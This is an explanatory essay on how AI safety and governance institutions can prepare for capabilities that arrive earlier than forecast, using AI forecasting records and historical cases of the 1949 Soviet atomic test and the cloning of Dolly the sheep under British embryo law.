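# Preparing safety and governance institutions for AI capabilities that arrive faster than expected

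## What it means for AI capabilities to arrive early

An AI capability or hazard arrives early when it appears well before the date that the institutions responsible for it had planned on. These institutions include the companies that build AI models (the labs), the evaluators that test the models, and the regulators that write and enforce the rules. All of them work to timetables. An evaluator builds a test hoping it will stay difficult for a year or two, and a legislature may take several years to pass a statute. If a frontier model (a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time) develops a capability sooner than they planned, the test is already too easy when the legislature is still considering the statute.

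Whether a capability arrives early depends on whose plan it is compared with. A ministry that planned for a capability in the next decade will get it early if it arrives in this one, even if a few forecasters expected it. A capability that surprises the press may still be on time for an agency that had prepared for it.

How much trouble an early arrival causes depends on two intervals. Lead time is the time between the first usable warning of a capability, meaning one that officials could act on, and the capability's arrival. Response time is the time an institution needs to go from a warning to a measure in force. If a riverside town hears of a flood two days ahead but needs three days to fill its sandbags, its lead time is two days and its response time is three, so the flood arrives a day before the sandbags are ready.

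Institutions can prepare part of their response before any warning comes. They can keep standing capacity, meaning staff, equipment, access and legal powers that are in place before anyone needs them, as a fire station does by keeping a crew on duty overnight. They can set a pre-agreed trigger, which is an observable condition that sets off a stated action. For example, a school can tell parents in October that it will close on any day when the classrooms are below a certain temperature, so nobody has to debate the decision that morning. Institutions can also keep a drafted rule, which is a law, plan or agreement written before it is needed and held ready for adoption.

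### Three doublings and an 18-month rule

Suppose a regulator worries about an AI capability, and today's models are at one-eighth of the dangerous level, which is three doublings away. Suppose also that a new rule takes 18 months from the first warning to take effect.

If the capability doubles every 7 months, the lead time is 3 × 7 = 21 months, and the regulator finishes with 3 months to spare. If it doubles every 3.5 months, the lead time is 10.5 months and the rule comes 7.5 months late. By then the capability has doubled more than twice again and is more than four times the level the regulator meant to guard against. The regulator finishes exactly on time if the doubling time is 6 months.

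The same calculation, worked backwards, shows how early the regulator would have to act. An 18-month process has to begin when models reach about a sixth of the dangerous level at the slower pace, or about a thirty-fifth at the faster pace. At a thirty-fifth, the capability may look too weak to justify a rule at all.

These two doubling times resemble real estimates. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for software tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum, compares METR's original estimate that this horizon doubles every 7 months with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for more recent models. The post predicts that the faster pace will fade in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a large share of the labs'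 computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

These figures are only an illustration, because task length does not measure danger and a real hazard need not grow by smooth doublings. The doubling time does seem more certain than the time horizons, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

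### How good the forecasts have been

An institution that knew the true doubling time could start early enough. The record gives only partial grounds for expecting it to know.

The fullest test of forecasts made several years ahead is a tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2022. It asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests) about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants had underestimated AI progress. On three benchmarks, or standard tests, covering competition mathematics, general knowledge and the reading of long passages, experts had given the actual results probabilities between 21 and 44 per cent, and superforecasters between 7 and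 20 per cent. They were furthest off on the International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

A single unlikely outcome is weak evidence that the participants underestimated AI progress. Higher results than they expected on all four AI questions are harder to attribute to luck, although the four are far from independent, since the same general advance in language models contributed to all of them. The participants did not underestimate all technology, as they expected cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024.

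On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 and the most famous open problem in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's Claude models. Independent mathematicians checked it with several proof-checking programs and announced the next day that every step was valid, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at dinner the night before had asked whether such a proof was still several years off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. That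 is weaker evidence that the proof came early than it sounds if the date came from a source like Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site about a short list of prize problems that includes Riemann's. The median answer there was December 2035, but only 17 people had given one, and the question counts only a solution that an AI system finds independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes.

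Forecasters have done much better when predicting a single year ahead. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scored a survey in which 421 people predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
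| SWE-bench Verified: real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional hacking-contest tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

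On the five benchmarks, the median forecaster was about right overall, but too high on one and well short on another. Some forecasters had help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 per cent while the survey was still open. The misses were mostly on real-world outcomes. Revenue was nearly double the forecast. The median forecaster also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. From forecasters' written reasons, Epoch AI concluded that many had reasonably doubted whether a model could devise a novel threat, but had also underrated how much a model could help somebody with only basic training. For a safety institution, underrating that help matters more than being several points off on a coding test.

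Most of these forecasters came to the survey through a newsletter or posts on X, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their accuracy doesn't help a government department that takes its planning dates from a more typical panel.

Good forecasters' predictions can also become outdated within weeks. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. The best time horizon was then about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 14.5 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, and on 3 March it lowered the estimate to about 12 hours after correcting a bug in its modelling. By early March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, considered the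 January forecasts much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by December.

No model had yet passed the 24-hour mark. The model was one doubling short of it with ten months left, and the estimate was loose, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. By Cotra's own account, the forecast went wrong in the choice of period used for the trend. It relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, taken from the trend since 2019. Calculated exactly, that trend gave about 16 hours by the end of 2026, whereas the trend since 2024 would have given 43 hours and the trend of 2025 alone 54. All three figures were available in January.

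In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the current trend. Planners can rely on that method only while the trend holds. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability at about the time in 2024 when reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared. Progress among those models was two to three times as fast as among the earlier kind. The three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and the fourth showed no acceleration, so the speedup may not extend to every capability that regulators care about.

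### When forecasts run ahead of events

Forecasts can also predict capabilities too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described month by month how AI might automate its own research and pass human ability by the end of 2027. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measured progress in the first year had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, though most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. For example, the scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent. An agency that had used the scenario as its timetable would have been ready too soon.

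That verdict changed before the end of the year. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speed-up of AI progress due to AI itself was five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4 per cent. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which tracks published forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, shows similar swings among other forecasters, whose dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

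Some critics think the swing of 2026 has gone too far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released on their own staff's use of AI. For the start of September, the extrapolation gave tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80 per cent success rate, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two strongest then publicly available, on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This is serious evidence about how soon AI will replace office workers, but it is less relevant to hazards such as hacking, where an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

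Many experts still expect the largest changes to be decades away. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which the median expert put one broad milestone at 2050 and the median superforecaster put it at 2047. To meet the milestone, a commercial AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80 per cent chance.

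The same experts had a harder time predicting the near future. Asked for the longest time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026, this time at 80 per cent success, they gave a median of 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts can consistently expect slow change across the whole economy and still be surprised by one narrow skill. But a single narrow skill can be enough to create a hazard, and a regulator can infer little about when that will happen from the date of the broad milestone.

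### Shortening the response

Better forecasting would help, and some ways to improve it are known. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did not beat simple extrapolation. Institutions also can't easily identify whom to trust on the larger risks, because participants' accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about the long run. The inputs to forecasts are also getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's staff find current models harder to measure.

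The regulator in the worked example was late because its response time exceeded its lead time. Another way for it to act in time is to shorten its response, which is partly under its control. The 18 months might break down as follows: 4 to hire people who can confirm the warning and to get them access to the models, 5 to agree that the finding calls for action, 6 to write the rule and 3 to adopt it. Standing capacity would save the first 4 months, a pre-agreed trigger the next 5 and a drafted rule the 6 after that. At the faster pace the regulator has 10.5 months, so any two of these preparations would be enough, but one would not, since even a finished draft leaves a response time of 12 months. With all three, the response would take 3 months, and the rule would be in time even if the capability doubled every five weeks.

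Real savings would be smaller, because a draft may need rewriting if the capability differs from the one it was written for, and officials can argue about whether a trigger's condition has been met. Preparation also costs money, since specialists draw salaries even in years when nothing happens. And a trigger works only as well as the measure it relies on. The 2025 survey included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but nobody could score it because OpenAI dropped the category that April.

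Forecasts are still useful for deciding which capabilities deserve a trained team or a finished draft. That decision depends on what models may be able to do, so a forecast can help even if its dates are off by years. An institution that prepares this way can tolerate larger errors in the dates, whereas waiting for a confident forecast before starting would make its response time depend on the forecasters too.

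## The first Soviet atomic test, 1949

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, almost four years before the date that American intelligence considered most probable. Moscow kept the test secret, but the United States found out within weeks because the Air Force was already flying aircraft with paper filters to catch radioactive dust. The US government was much less ready to decide how to respond.

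### The estimates and the uranium

The Office of Reports and Estimates, the analytical arm of what became the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), made its first forecast of the Soviet bomb in October 1946, predicting one between 1950 and 1953. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent to President Harry Truman in July 1948, called a bomb by mid-1950 "remotely possible" and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. In *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, the CIA historian Steury (2005) observes that the projections became more precise but less accurate as the analysts worked on them.

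Steury says the projection of a Soviet bomb in 1953 last appeared on 24 August 1949, five days before the test. But Burr (2009), in a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents, cites a CIA memorandum that repeated it on 20 September, three weeks after the test. Its writers had little contact with the scientists who were already analysing debris from the test.

Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee in October that the error was only "a few months", which is roughly fair if the forecast was mid-1950. The committee's chairman responded by reading out the most probable date, mid-1953. A department that had planned for mid-1950 would have been ten months late, and one that had planned for mid-1953 would have been nearly four years late.

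With very little information from inside the Soviet Union, the analysts reasoned from what a bomb programme needs. Reactors make plutonium from uranium, so the supply of ore limits how much plutonium a country can produce. Pre-war geological surveys showed no rich ore on Soviet territory. The United States controlled nearly all the known ore containing at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain were also buying up foreign supplies and blocking exports of refining equipment.

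This reasoning almost entirely discounted low-grade ore. Houghton (2013) points out in *The Principal Uncertainty* that such ore is plentiful and good enough to start with, although refining it may take longer. By 1946 the Soviets were mining usable deposits in the Urals that Western analysts had no direct evidence of.

They did have indirect evidence. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was producing very pure calcium, which chemists can use to separate uranium metal from its ore. Output soon reached 30 tons a month, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. With 30 tons of calcium a month, the Soviets could have produced 60 tons of uranium metal a month. Shipping papers from July 1947 showed three railway wagons of the calcium leaving for a Soviet uranium plant.

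In June 1947 the analysts calculated that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors. They dismissed the result because they believed the Soviets had too little uranium for a project of that size, with 514 tons of oxide in hand and 2,200 tons in reserves. They concluded that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, the stage the Americans had reached in December 1942. The Americans had needed 31 months to get from there to their first test, which, counted from June 1947, gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test.

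American experience was a poor guide to how fast the Soviets could build a bomb. Soviet scientists knew from Hiroshima that a bomb would work, and they had stolen American designs, which by Burr's account saved them a year or two. The Office of Reports and Estimates did not believe that spying had helped them.

Analysts got better evidence shortly before the test, but they still lacked an essential part of it. According to a State Department note on the estimate of 1 July 1949, they had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, one of two materials then suitable for controlling the reaction in a plutonium reactor. If the Soviets relied on heavy water alone, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. The other material was very pure graphite, but there were "not even low grade rumors" about Soviet graphite. The analysts did not rule out graphite, and they kept mid-1950 as the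 earliest date for a bomb, partly because they had signs of a finished plutonium extraction plant. The reactor that supplied the plutonium for the Soviet bomb used graphite.

Some people outside the intelligence agencies had made more accurate estimates. In June 1945 a committee of scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, told the secretary of war that the Soviets would need three or four years at most. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, said fifteen to twenty years. He had asked the manufacturers who built the American plants how long Soviet industry would take to copy them, and they expected it to take a long time. Houghton argues that officials discounted the scientists' estimate partly because many of the scientists were campaigning for international control of atomic energy.

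### Building the detection network

Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body in charge of American nuclear work, pushed hard for a way to detect foreign tests. In April 1947 he wrote that continuous monitoring of radioactivity in the upper atmosphere might be the only way to discover one. The CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, had already asked other departments on 14 March to form a committee on the subject. The committee's report of 30 June, Central Intelligence Group's *Long Range Detection of Atomic Explosions* (1947), estimated that a complete network of listening posts, earthquake stations, and air and water sampling would take about two years. The committee added that suitably equipped planes could start sampling flights at once, and needed to, because nobody could recognise bomb debris without first measuring the ordinary radioactivity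 of the air.

The commission's chairman called a two-year wait unacceptable. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Strauss then went to James Forrestal, the navy secretary, who was astonished to learn that no one was watching. Strauss warned that if the armed forces refused the job, the commission would have to ask Congress for aircraft, and Congress would find out about the gap. On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, gave the job to the Army Air Forces, which became the separate US Air Force two days later.

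The two-year period that began with the committee's report ended two months before the Soviet test. If officials had instead counted back two years from mid-1953, they could have waited until mid-1951 to start.

Eisenhower's order came with no money and no priority. In December a panel under Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the American bomb, had "grave doubts" that the necessary techniques existed. Oppenheimer expected the debris from an explosion high in the air to be too fine and thinly spread for a filter to catch. But the chief scientist of Tracerlab, a small instrument company that became the Air Force's main contractor, calculated that the hot vapour would condense into larger grains. In spring 1948, aircraft collected usable debris thousands of miles from American tests in the Pacific, which proved the company right.

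The programme remained short of money. Reviewers cut a request for $30 million to $12 million and then to $6 million, according to Northrup and Rock's 1966 history for the CIA's internal journal, which draws on Doyle Northrup's years as the programme's technical director. By spring 1949 the Air Force was routinely operating what it called an interim network, but the full system was still unfinished.

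### Alert 112

Crews on the long flights over the North Pacific changed the filter paper every three hours without knowing why. Technicians measured the papers after landing. If a reading was above a fixed threshold, the network raised an alert, more aircraft went up, and the paper went to a laboratory. The network had raised 111 alerts by September 1949, all from natural causes.

On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter paper that registered 85 radioactive counts a minute, above the threshold of 50. A second filter paper from the same plane registered 153. Over the next two weeks, special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples, 167 of which registered over 1,000 counts a minute. On 9 September, Hillenkoetter (1949), in *Report of Surveilance*, still listed four possible causes: an atomic explosion in Asia, a volcano, gases from the American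 plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet plant.

Tracerlab's chemists could tell these apart by dating the debris. A nuclear explosion creates many radioactive isotopes (variants of an element with atoms of different weights) at one moment and in known proportions, and each isotope then decays at its own rate. Half of any quantity of molybdenum-99 is gone after about 2.75 days, and half of any barium-140 after about 12.75 days. Eleven days after an explosion a sixteenth of the molybdenum remains and 55 per cent of the barium, so the ratio between them has fallen to about a ninth of its starting value. A chemist who measures a ninth can therefore count back eleven days. In general, the age is

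t = log₂(R₀ / R) ÷ (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)

where R₀ is the ratio at the start, R the ratio now, and T₁ and T₂ the shorter and longer half-lives. If several pairs of isotopes give the same date, they formed together in an explosion. A reactor forms them over months, so its waste gives dates that disagree.

Tracerlab's dates agreed. *Invention & Technology* puts the company's result within an hour of the true time. The Air Force's chief of staff, Hoyt Vandenberg, gave the defence secretary a more cautious range of 26 to 29 August. The Los Alamos weapons laboratory, the Navy and the British analysed samples of their own. A panel of scientists under Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, reviewed all the results and confirmed on 20 September that they pointed to a bomb. On the same day, the CIA's analysts issued the memorandum that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for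 the first Soviet bomb.

Truman announced the test on 23 September. Northrup and Rock recall that officials were still considering that day whether to wait a few days for further analysis, until someone telephoned to say that a rumour of the test would be on the streets within an hour.

### How much was luck

Until 1 August the alert threshold for airborne filters had been 100 counts a minute. At that level the first filter paper would not have raised an alert, though the second would have if someone had measured it. A proposed budget cut was a bigger danger. In mid-September, while Tracerlab's chemists were working day and night on the samples, a defence research panel appointed in the spring recommended cutting the programme's funds for the year to $1.7 million less than it had already committed. The Research and Development Board, which oversaw military research, accepted this and ordered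 the spending to stop. Its chairman reversed the order because of what the filters had just caught. If the panel had reported in June, the programme's defenders would have had to argue against the cut with a record of 111 false alarms and no detected bomb.

Even without one lucky flight, the Americans would very probably have found the cloud once it was over the Pacific, because the Navy had its own detection system. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, who worked on the system, describe it in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. They collected rain from clean aluminium roofs at Kodiak in Alaska and in Washington, added a chemical that made the radioactive particles sink, and analysed the sediment. Kodiak's detectors gave a strong signal in the rain of 6 to 12 September, and analysis of the sediment dated the explosion to no earlier than about 24 August. The Navy had asked for $80,000 to set up a network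 of such stations.

They were luckier in the timing, since the Navy's stations were ready only in April 1949 and the Air Force had no routine filter flights eighteen months before the Soviet test. The sound and earthquake stations would not have made up for the lack of Navy stations and filter flights. They reported nothing at the time, and only a later search of the sound recordings found faint traces at two stations. If everyone had missed the first test, the next opportunity would have been the second, in September 1951.

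### Deciding what to do

Savage (1949), a State Department official, recorded how the diplomats prepared. At half past five on 19 September, George Kennan, who headed the department's planning staff, told four colleagues about the explosion and asked for answers to the questions that would follow an announcement. Kennan, Savage and another of the four were still working on the answers at Kennan's house that night. Two days later, President Truman was not ready to speak. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, and the British foreign secretary opposed an announcement, and Truman's press secretary thought Americans already had enough bad news, with strikes looming. At nine in the morning on the 23rd, the drafters learned that Truman would make the statement at eleven.

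Officials had answers ready for the press but no agreed government policy to explain. Truman (1949), in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, assured the public that the government had always taken the probability of a foreign bomb into account, but it had no plan with agreed steps. In early October the Air Force was still working out which American cities Soviet bombers could reach, and it greatly overestimated the threat.

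The largest decision was whether to build the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful weapon that the physicist Edward Teller had wanted to build for years. The General Advisory Committee (1949), the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, met on 29 and 30 October to consider whether the commission was doing enough for the country's security, and advised against an all-out effort to build the bomb. Truman overruled them on 31 January 1950, more than four months after announcing the Soviet test, although nobody yet had a workable design. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one in 1951, and the first full test followed in 1952.

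On the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, Truman also ordered a review of American strategy. The review produced NSC-68, an April 1950 report that called for a massive increase in military spending. Truman hesitated over the cost and accepted the programme only after North Korea invaded the South in June.

The government detected the test much faster than it decided how to respond. The detection programme already had aircraft, laboratories and an agreed threshold for action, so it sent up more planes within a day or two of a reading on a Saturday. Officials had no agreed trigger for decisions about weapons and strategy, and no draft plan to work from. A plan written in 1947 might have been a bad one, and the four months they took was not long for such a large decision. But the hydrogen bomb was already an active proposal, and officials could have debated it before the Soviet test. Instead,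 they debated it amid alarm at a Soviet bomb and a communist victory in China.

### Wohlstetter and Betts on failed warnings

Two later theories help explain why the estimates went wrong. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied why the United States was surprised by Japan's 1941 attack despite having many clues. She called the clues signals, and the mass of irrelevant or contradictory information around them noise. Signals that seem obvious after an attack are hard to pick out from the noise beforehand.

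The analysts singled out the Bitterfeld calcium, had it tested and calculated what it meant, so noise did not hide this signal. They rejected the answer because they trusted an old geological figure more. Wohlstetter's account fits better where it argues that people find it hard to accept signals of something they think unlikely. The analysts also gave the Soviet bomb too little attention. Steury counts about 80 estimates from their office between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to it.

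Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in a 1978 article subtitled *Why Intelligence Failures Are Inevitable* that no reform can eliminate such failures. Evidence is usually ambiguous, and every remedy has drawbacks. For example, analysts who warn more readily also raise more false alarms, and their readers stop heeding them. Betts thought that the worst errors most often came from the leaders who receive intelligence rather than from the analysts. In 1949 the analysts made the main error, although Truman's doubts that the Soviets could build a bomb at all are unlikely to have encouraged a bolder estimate.

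Some error was probably inevitable. In 1945 nobody could have proved that the scientists' estimate of three or four years was better than Groves's estimate of fifteen to twenty, and Groves knew more than almost anyone about building bomb factories. But an error of four years was avoidable, because by the end of 1947 the CIA had the calcium figures, the shipping papers and a chemical analysis that confirmed what the calcium was for.

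The network also shows one way to handle false alarms. Its staff could keep taking alerts seriously after 111 mistakes because each one required only some extra flights and laboratory work, and because chemical analysis could settle the matter within days. A low threshold for alerts is practical when a more reliable second test can check them, and this is also relevant to testing AI models today. The analysts who estimated the date of the Soviet bomb had no such test, so nothing could prove them wrong until the Soviets tested the bomb.

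## The cloning of Dolly the sheep and British embryo law

In February 1997 the Roslin Institute, an animal research centre near Edinburgh, announced that it had cloned an adult sheep, which leading biologists had thought impossible. Britain already had an embryo law and a regulator to enforce it, whereas the American government had to work out its policy after the Soviet atomic test of 1949. The British law's weak point was that it defined a human embryo as the product of fertilisation, and Roslin had created Dolly without fertilising an egg.

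### Why biologists thought it impossible

Nearly all the cells of an adult animal carry the same genes in their nuclei, but each type of cell uses only some of them. To clone an adult, scientists have to move the nucleus of one of its cells into an egg and get that nucleus to behave like the nucleus of a new embryo. The animal scientists First and Prather recount in a review that such transfers worked in amphibians with nuclei from very early embryos but seldom with nuclei from specialised tissue. Results in mammals were worse. Two researchers reported in 1981 that they had produced three mice from the nuclei of embryo cells, but other laboratories could not repeat the result.

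In *Inability of mouse blastomere nuclei transferred to enucleated zygotes to support development*, McGrath and Solter (1984) tested how soon a nucleus loses the ability to support development. They removed the nuclei from one-cell mouse embryos and put in nuclei from embryos at later stages. Nuclei from two-cell embryos could support the first few days of development, but nuclei from four-cell and eight-cell embryos could not. If a nucleus lost this ability after two cell divisions, there seemed to be no hope of using one from an adult. McGrath and Solter concluded that cloning mammals by simple nuclear transfer was biologically impossible.

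Their conclusion held for their method but not for mammals in general. By 1986 other scientists had made nuclear transfer work in farm animals, still using nuclei from embryos but putting them into unfertilised eggs. The Roslin team then did it with an adult cell. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning and statutory interpretation* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017) describes how the team removed the nucleus from a sheep's egg, used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with a whole cell from another sheep's mammary gland, and started development with chemical signals. The team produced one lamb from 277 attempts.

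### What Britain had in place

Britain's preparations began with the birth of the first test-tube baby in 1978. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. The committee reported in 1984, Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority followed in 1991. The House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology called the Authority the first statutory body of its type in the world. The process took 13 years. At the same pace, a country that started from nothing when Roslin announced Dolly in 1997 would have had its regulator in 2010.

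The Act made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Authority, and nobody could keep one for more than 14 days. Soon after the announcement, the Authority said that anyone using Dolly's method on human cells would need a licence, and that it would issue none for treating patients. For the next four years, this refusal was Britain's only ban on cloning babies, and it was effective only if the Act required a licence for Dolly's method.

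Two phrases in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* put that in doubt. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but Dolly's method uses no sperm, so no fertilisation takes place. The Act also forbade the Authority to license "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with one from a person or another embryo. According to Progress Educational Trust's *never mind the law on cloning*, the drafters meant this to outlaw human cloning. But Dolly's makers had removed the nucleus of an unfertilised egg, which is not an embryo. The banned procedure is close to what McGrath and Solter did in mice in 1984. Researchers on farm animals had switched to unfertilised eggs by 1986, so the wording was out of date before Parliament passed it.

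In Parliament, Baroness Knight listed people who had warned ministers that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, including a former attorney-general and a member of the Authority (Hansard, 2001). Ministers relied instead on their counsel's 1997 advice that a court would consider the Act's purpose as well as its literal words. They had also promised a separate law against cloning babies but left it out of their legislative programme for 2001.

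### Nineteen days in 2001

In January 2001 Parliament widened the purposes for which the Authority could license embryo research, and ministers took this to allow licensed research on cloned embryos. The Pro-Life Alliance, a pressure group opposed to cloning and to any research that destroys embryos, asked the High Court to declare that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. It hoped such a ruling would force Parliament to respond with a complete ban.

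On 15 November Mr Justice Crane ruled in the Alliance's favour. He thought the government had a "powerful case" and accepted that a cloned embryo is naturally called an embryo, but he applied the definition literally. As the law then stood, anyone in Britain could make a cloned human embryo without a licence, whether for research or to produce a child.

An Italian fertility doctor, Severino Antinori, was already promising to clone a human. Lord Brennan told the House of Lords, the upper chamber of Parliament, that Antinori had reportedly responded to the ruling within a day by proposing a programme in Britain. On 25 November an American company announced that it had cloned human embryos. The next day the government brought an emergency bill to the Lords and allowed one day for all its stages there. The bill became the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* on 4 December, 19 days after the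 ruling.

The new Act's single offence was placing in a woman a human embryo created "otherwise than by fertilisation", and it carried a maximum sentence of ten years. Lord Hunt, the health minister in charge, explained that the bill avoided the word "cloning" because people used it in different ways and the science was moving quickly. With this wording, the ban covered embryos made by unforeseen methods, which had escaped control under the 1990 definition.

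Legislating so quickly had drawbacks. Ministers left cloning for research unregulated while they appealed. Baroness Walmsley complained that the bill gave cloned embryos only one of the four protections that other embryos had, since it didn't stop anyone from implanting them in animals, exporting them or experimenting on them after 14 days. Parliament also acted only weeks before a Lords committee on the subject was due to report. The committee's chairman, the Bishop of Oxford, said that none of its witnesses had supported cloning babies. This agreement helps explain how Parliament could act in 19 days. Legislation on a technology with influential defenders would probably take much longer.

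### How the courts applied an old law to a new technique

On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court. Progress Educational Trust's *cloned embryos are covered by uk law* quotes Lord Phillips as saying that Parliament would certainly have included the technique if it had known of it in 1990. The court read extra words into the definition, so that fertilisation had to be complete only if it had produced the embryo.

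Lord Phillips recognised that this left gaps elsewhere in the Act. The 14-day limit ran from the mixing of sperm and egg, so for a cloned embryo it would never begin. The Act also required consent from people who gave sperm or eggs, but not from someone whose skin cell was used to clone them. He thought these gaps either made no practical difference or were ones the Authority could fill by attaching conditions to its licences. Licence conditions were an option only because a regulator with wide discretion already existed.

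The Law Lords, then Britain's highest court, settled the matter on 13 March 2003 in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, named after the Alliance's director. They all agreed that the 1990 Act covered cloned embryos. Lord Bingham reached that result without adding words to the Act. He took "where fertilisation is complete" to specify when a fertilised egg came under the Act's protection, not to require that every embryo be fertilised. He read the ban on replacing an embryo's nucleus much more literally, so it did not cover Dolly's method, in which no embryo exists until the new nucleus is in place. The Authority could therefore license cloning for research and refuse it for making babies, as ministers had assumed since 1997.

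The Law Lords relied on a test that Lord Wilberforce had set out in a 1981 case about abortion. A court first presumes that Parliament was legislating for the facts it knew. It may apply the statute to new facts if they are of the same kind, or if the statute has a clear purpose that can be fulfilled only by extending it. It should be more reluctant if Parliament meant the statute to be narrow, and much more reluctant if the new facts differ in kind. It may never fill a gap by asking what Parliament would have done, and Lord Phillips's remark about 1990 is somewhat at odds with that rule.

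Cloned embryos clearly met the test because they are living human embryos outside the body, like those in any fertility clinic. Lord Steyn, another of the judges, found that Parliament had meant to protect all such embryos, however they were created.

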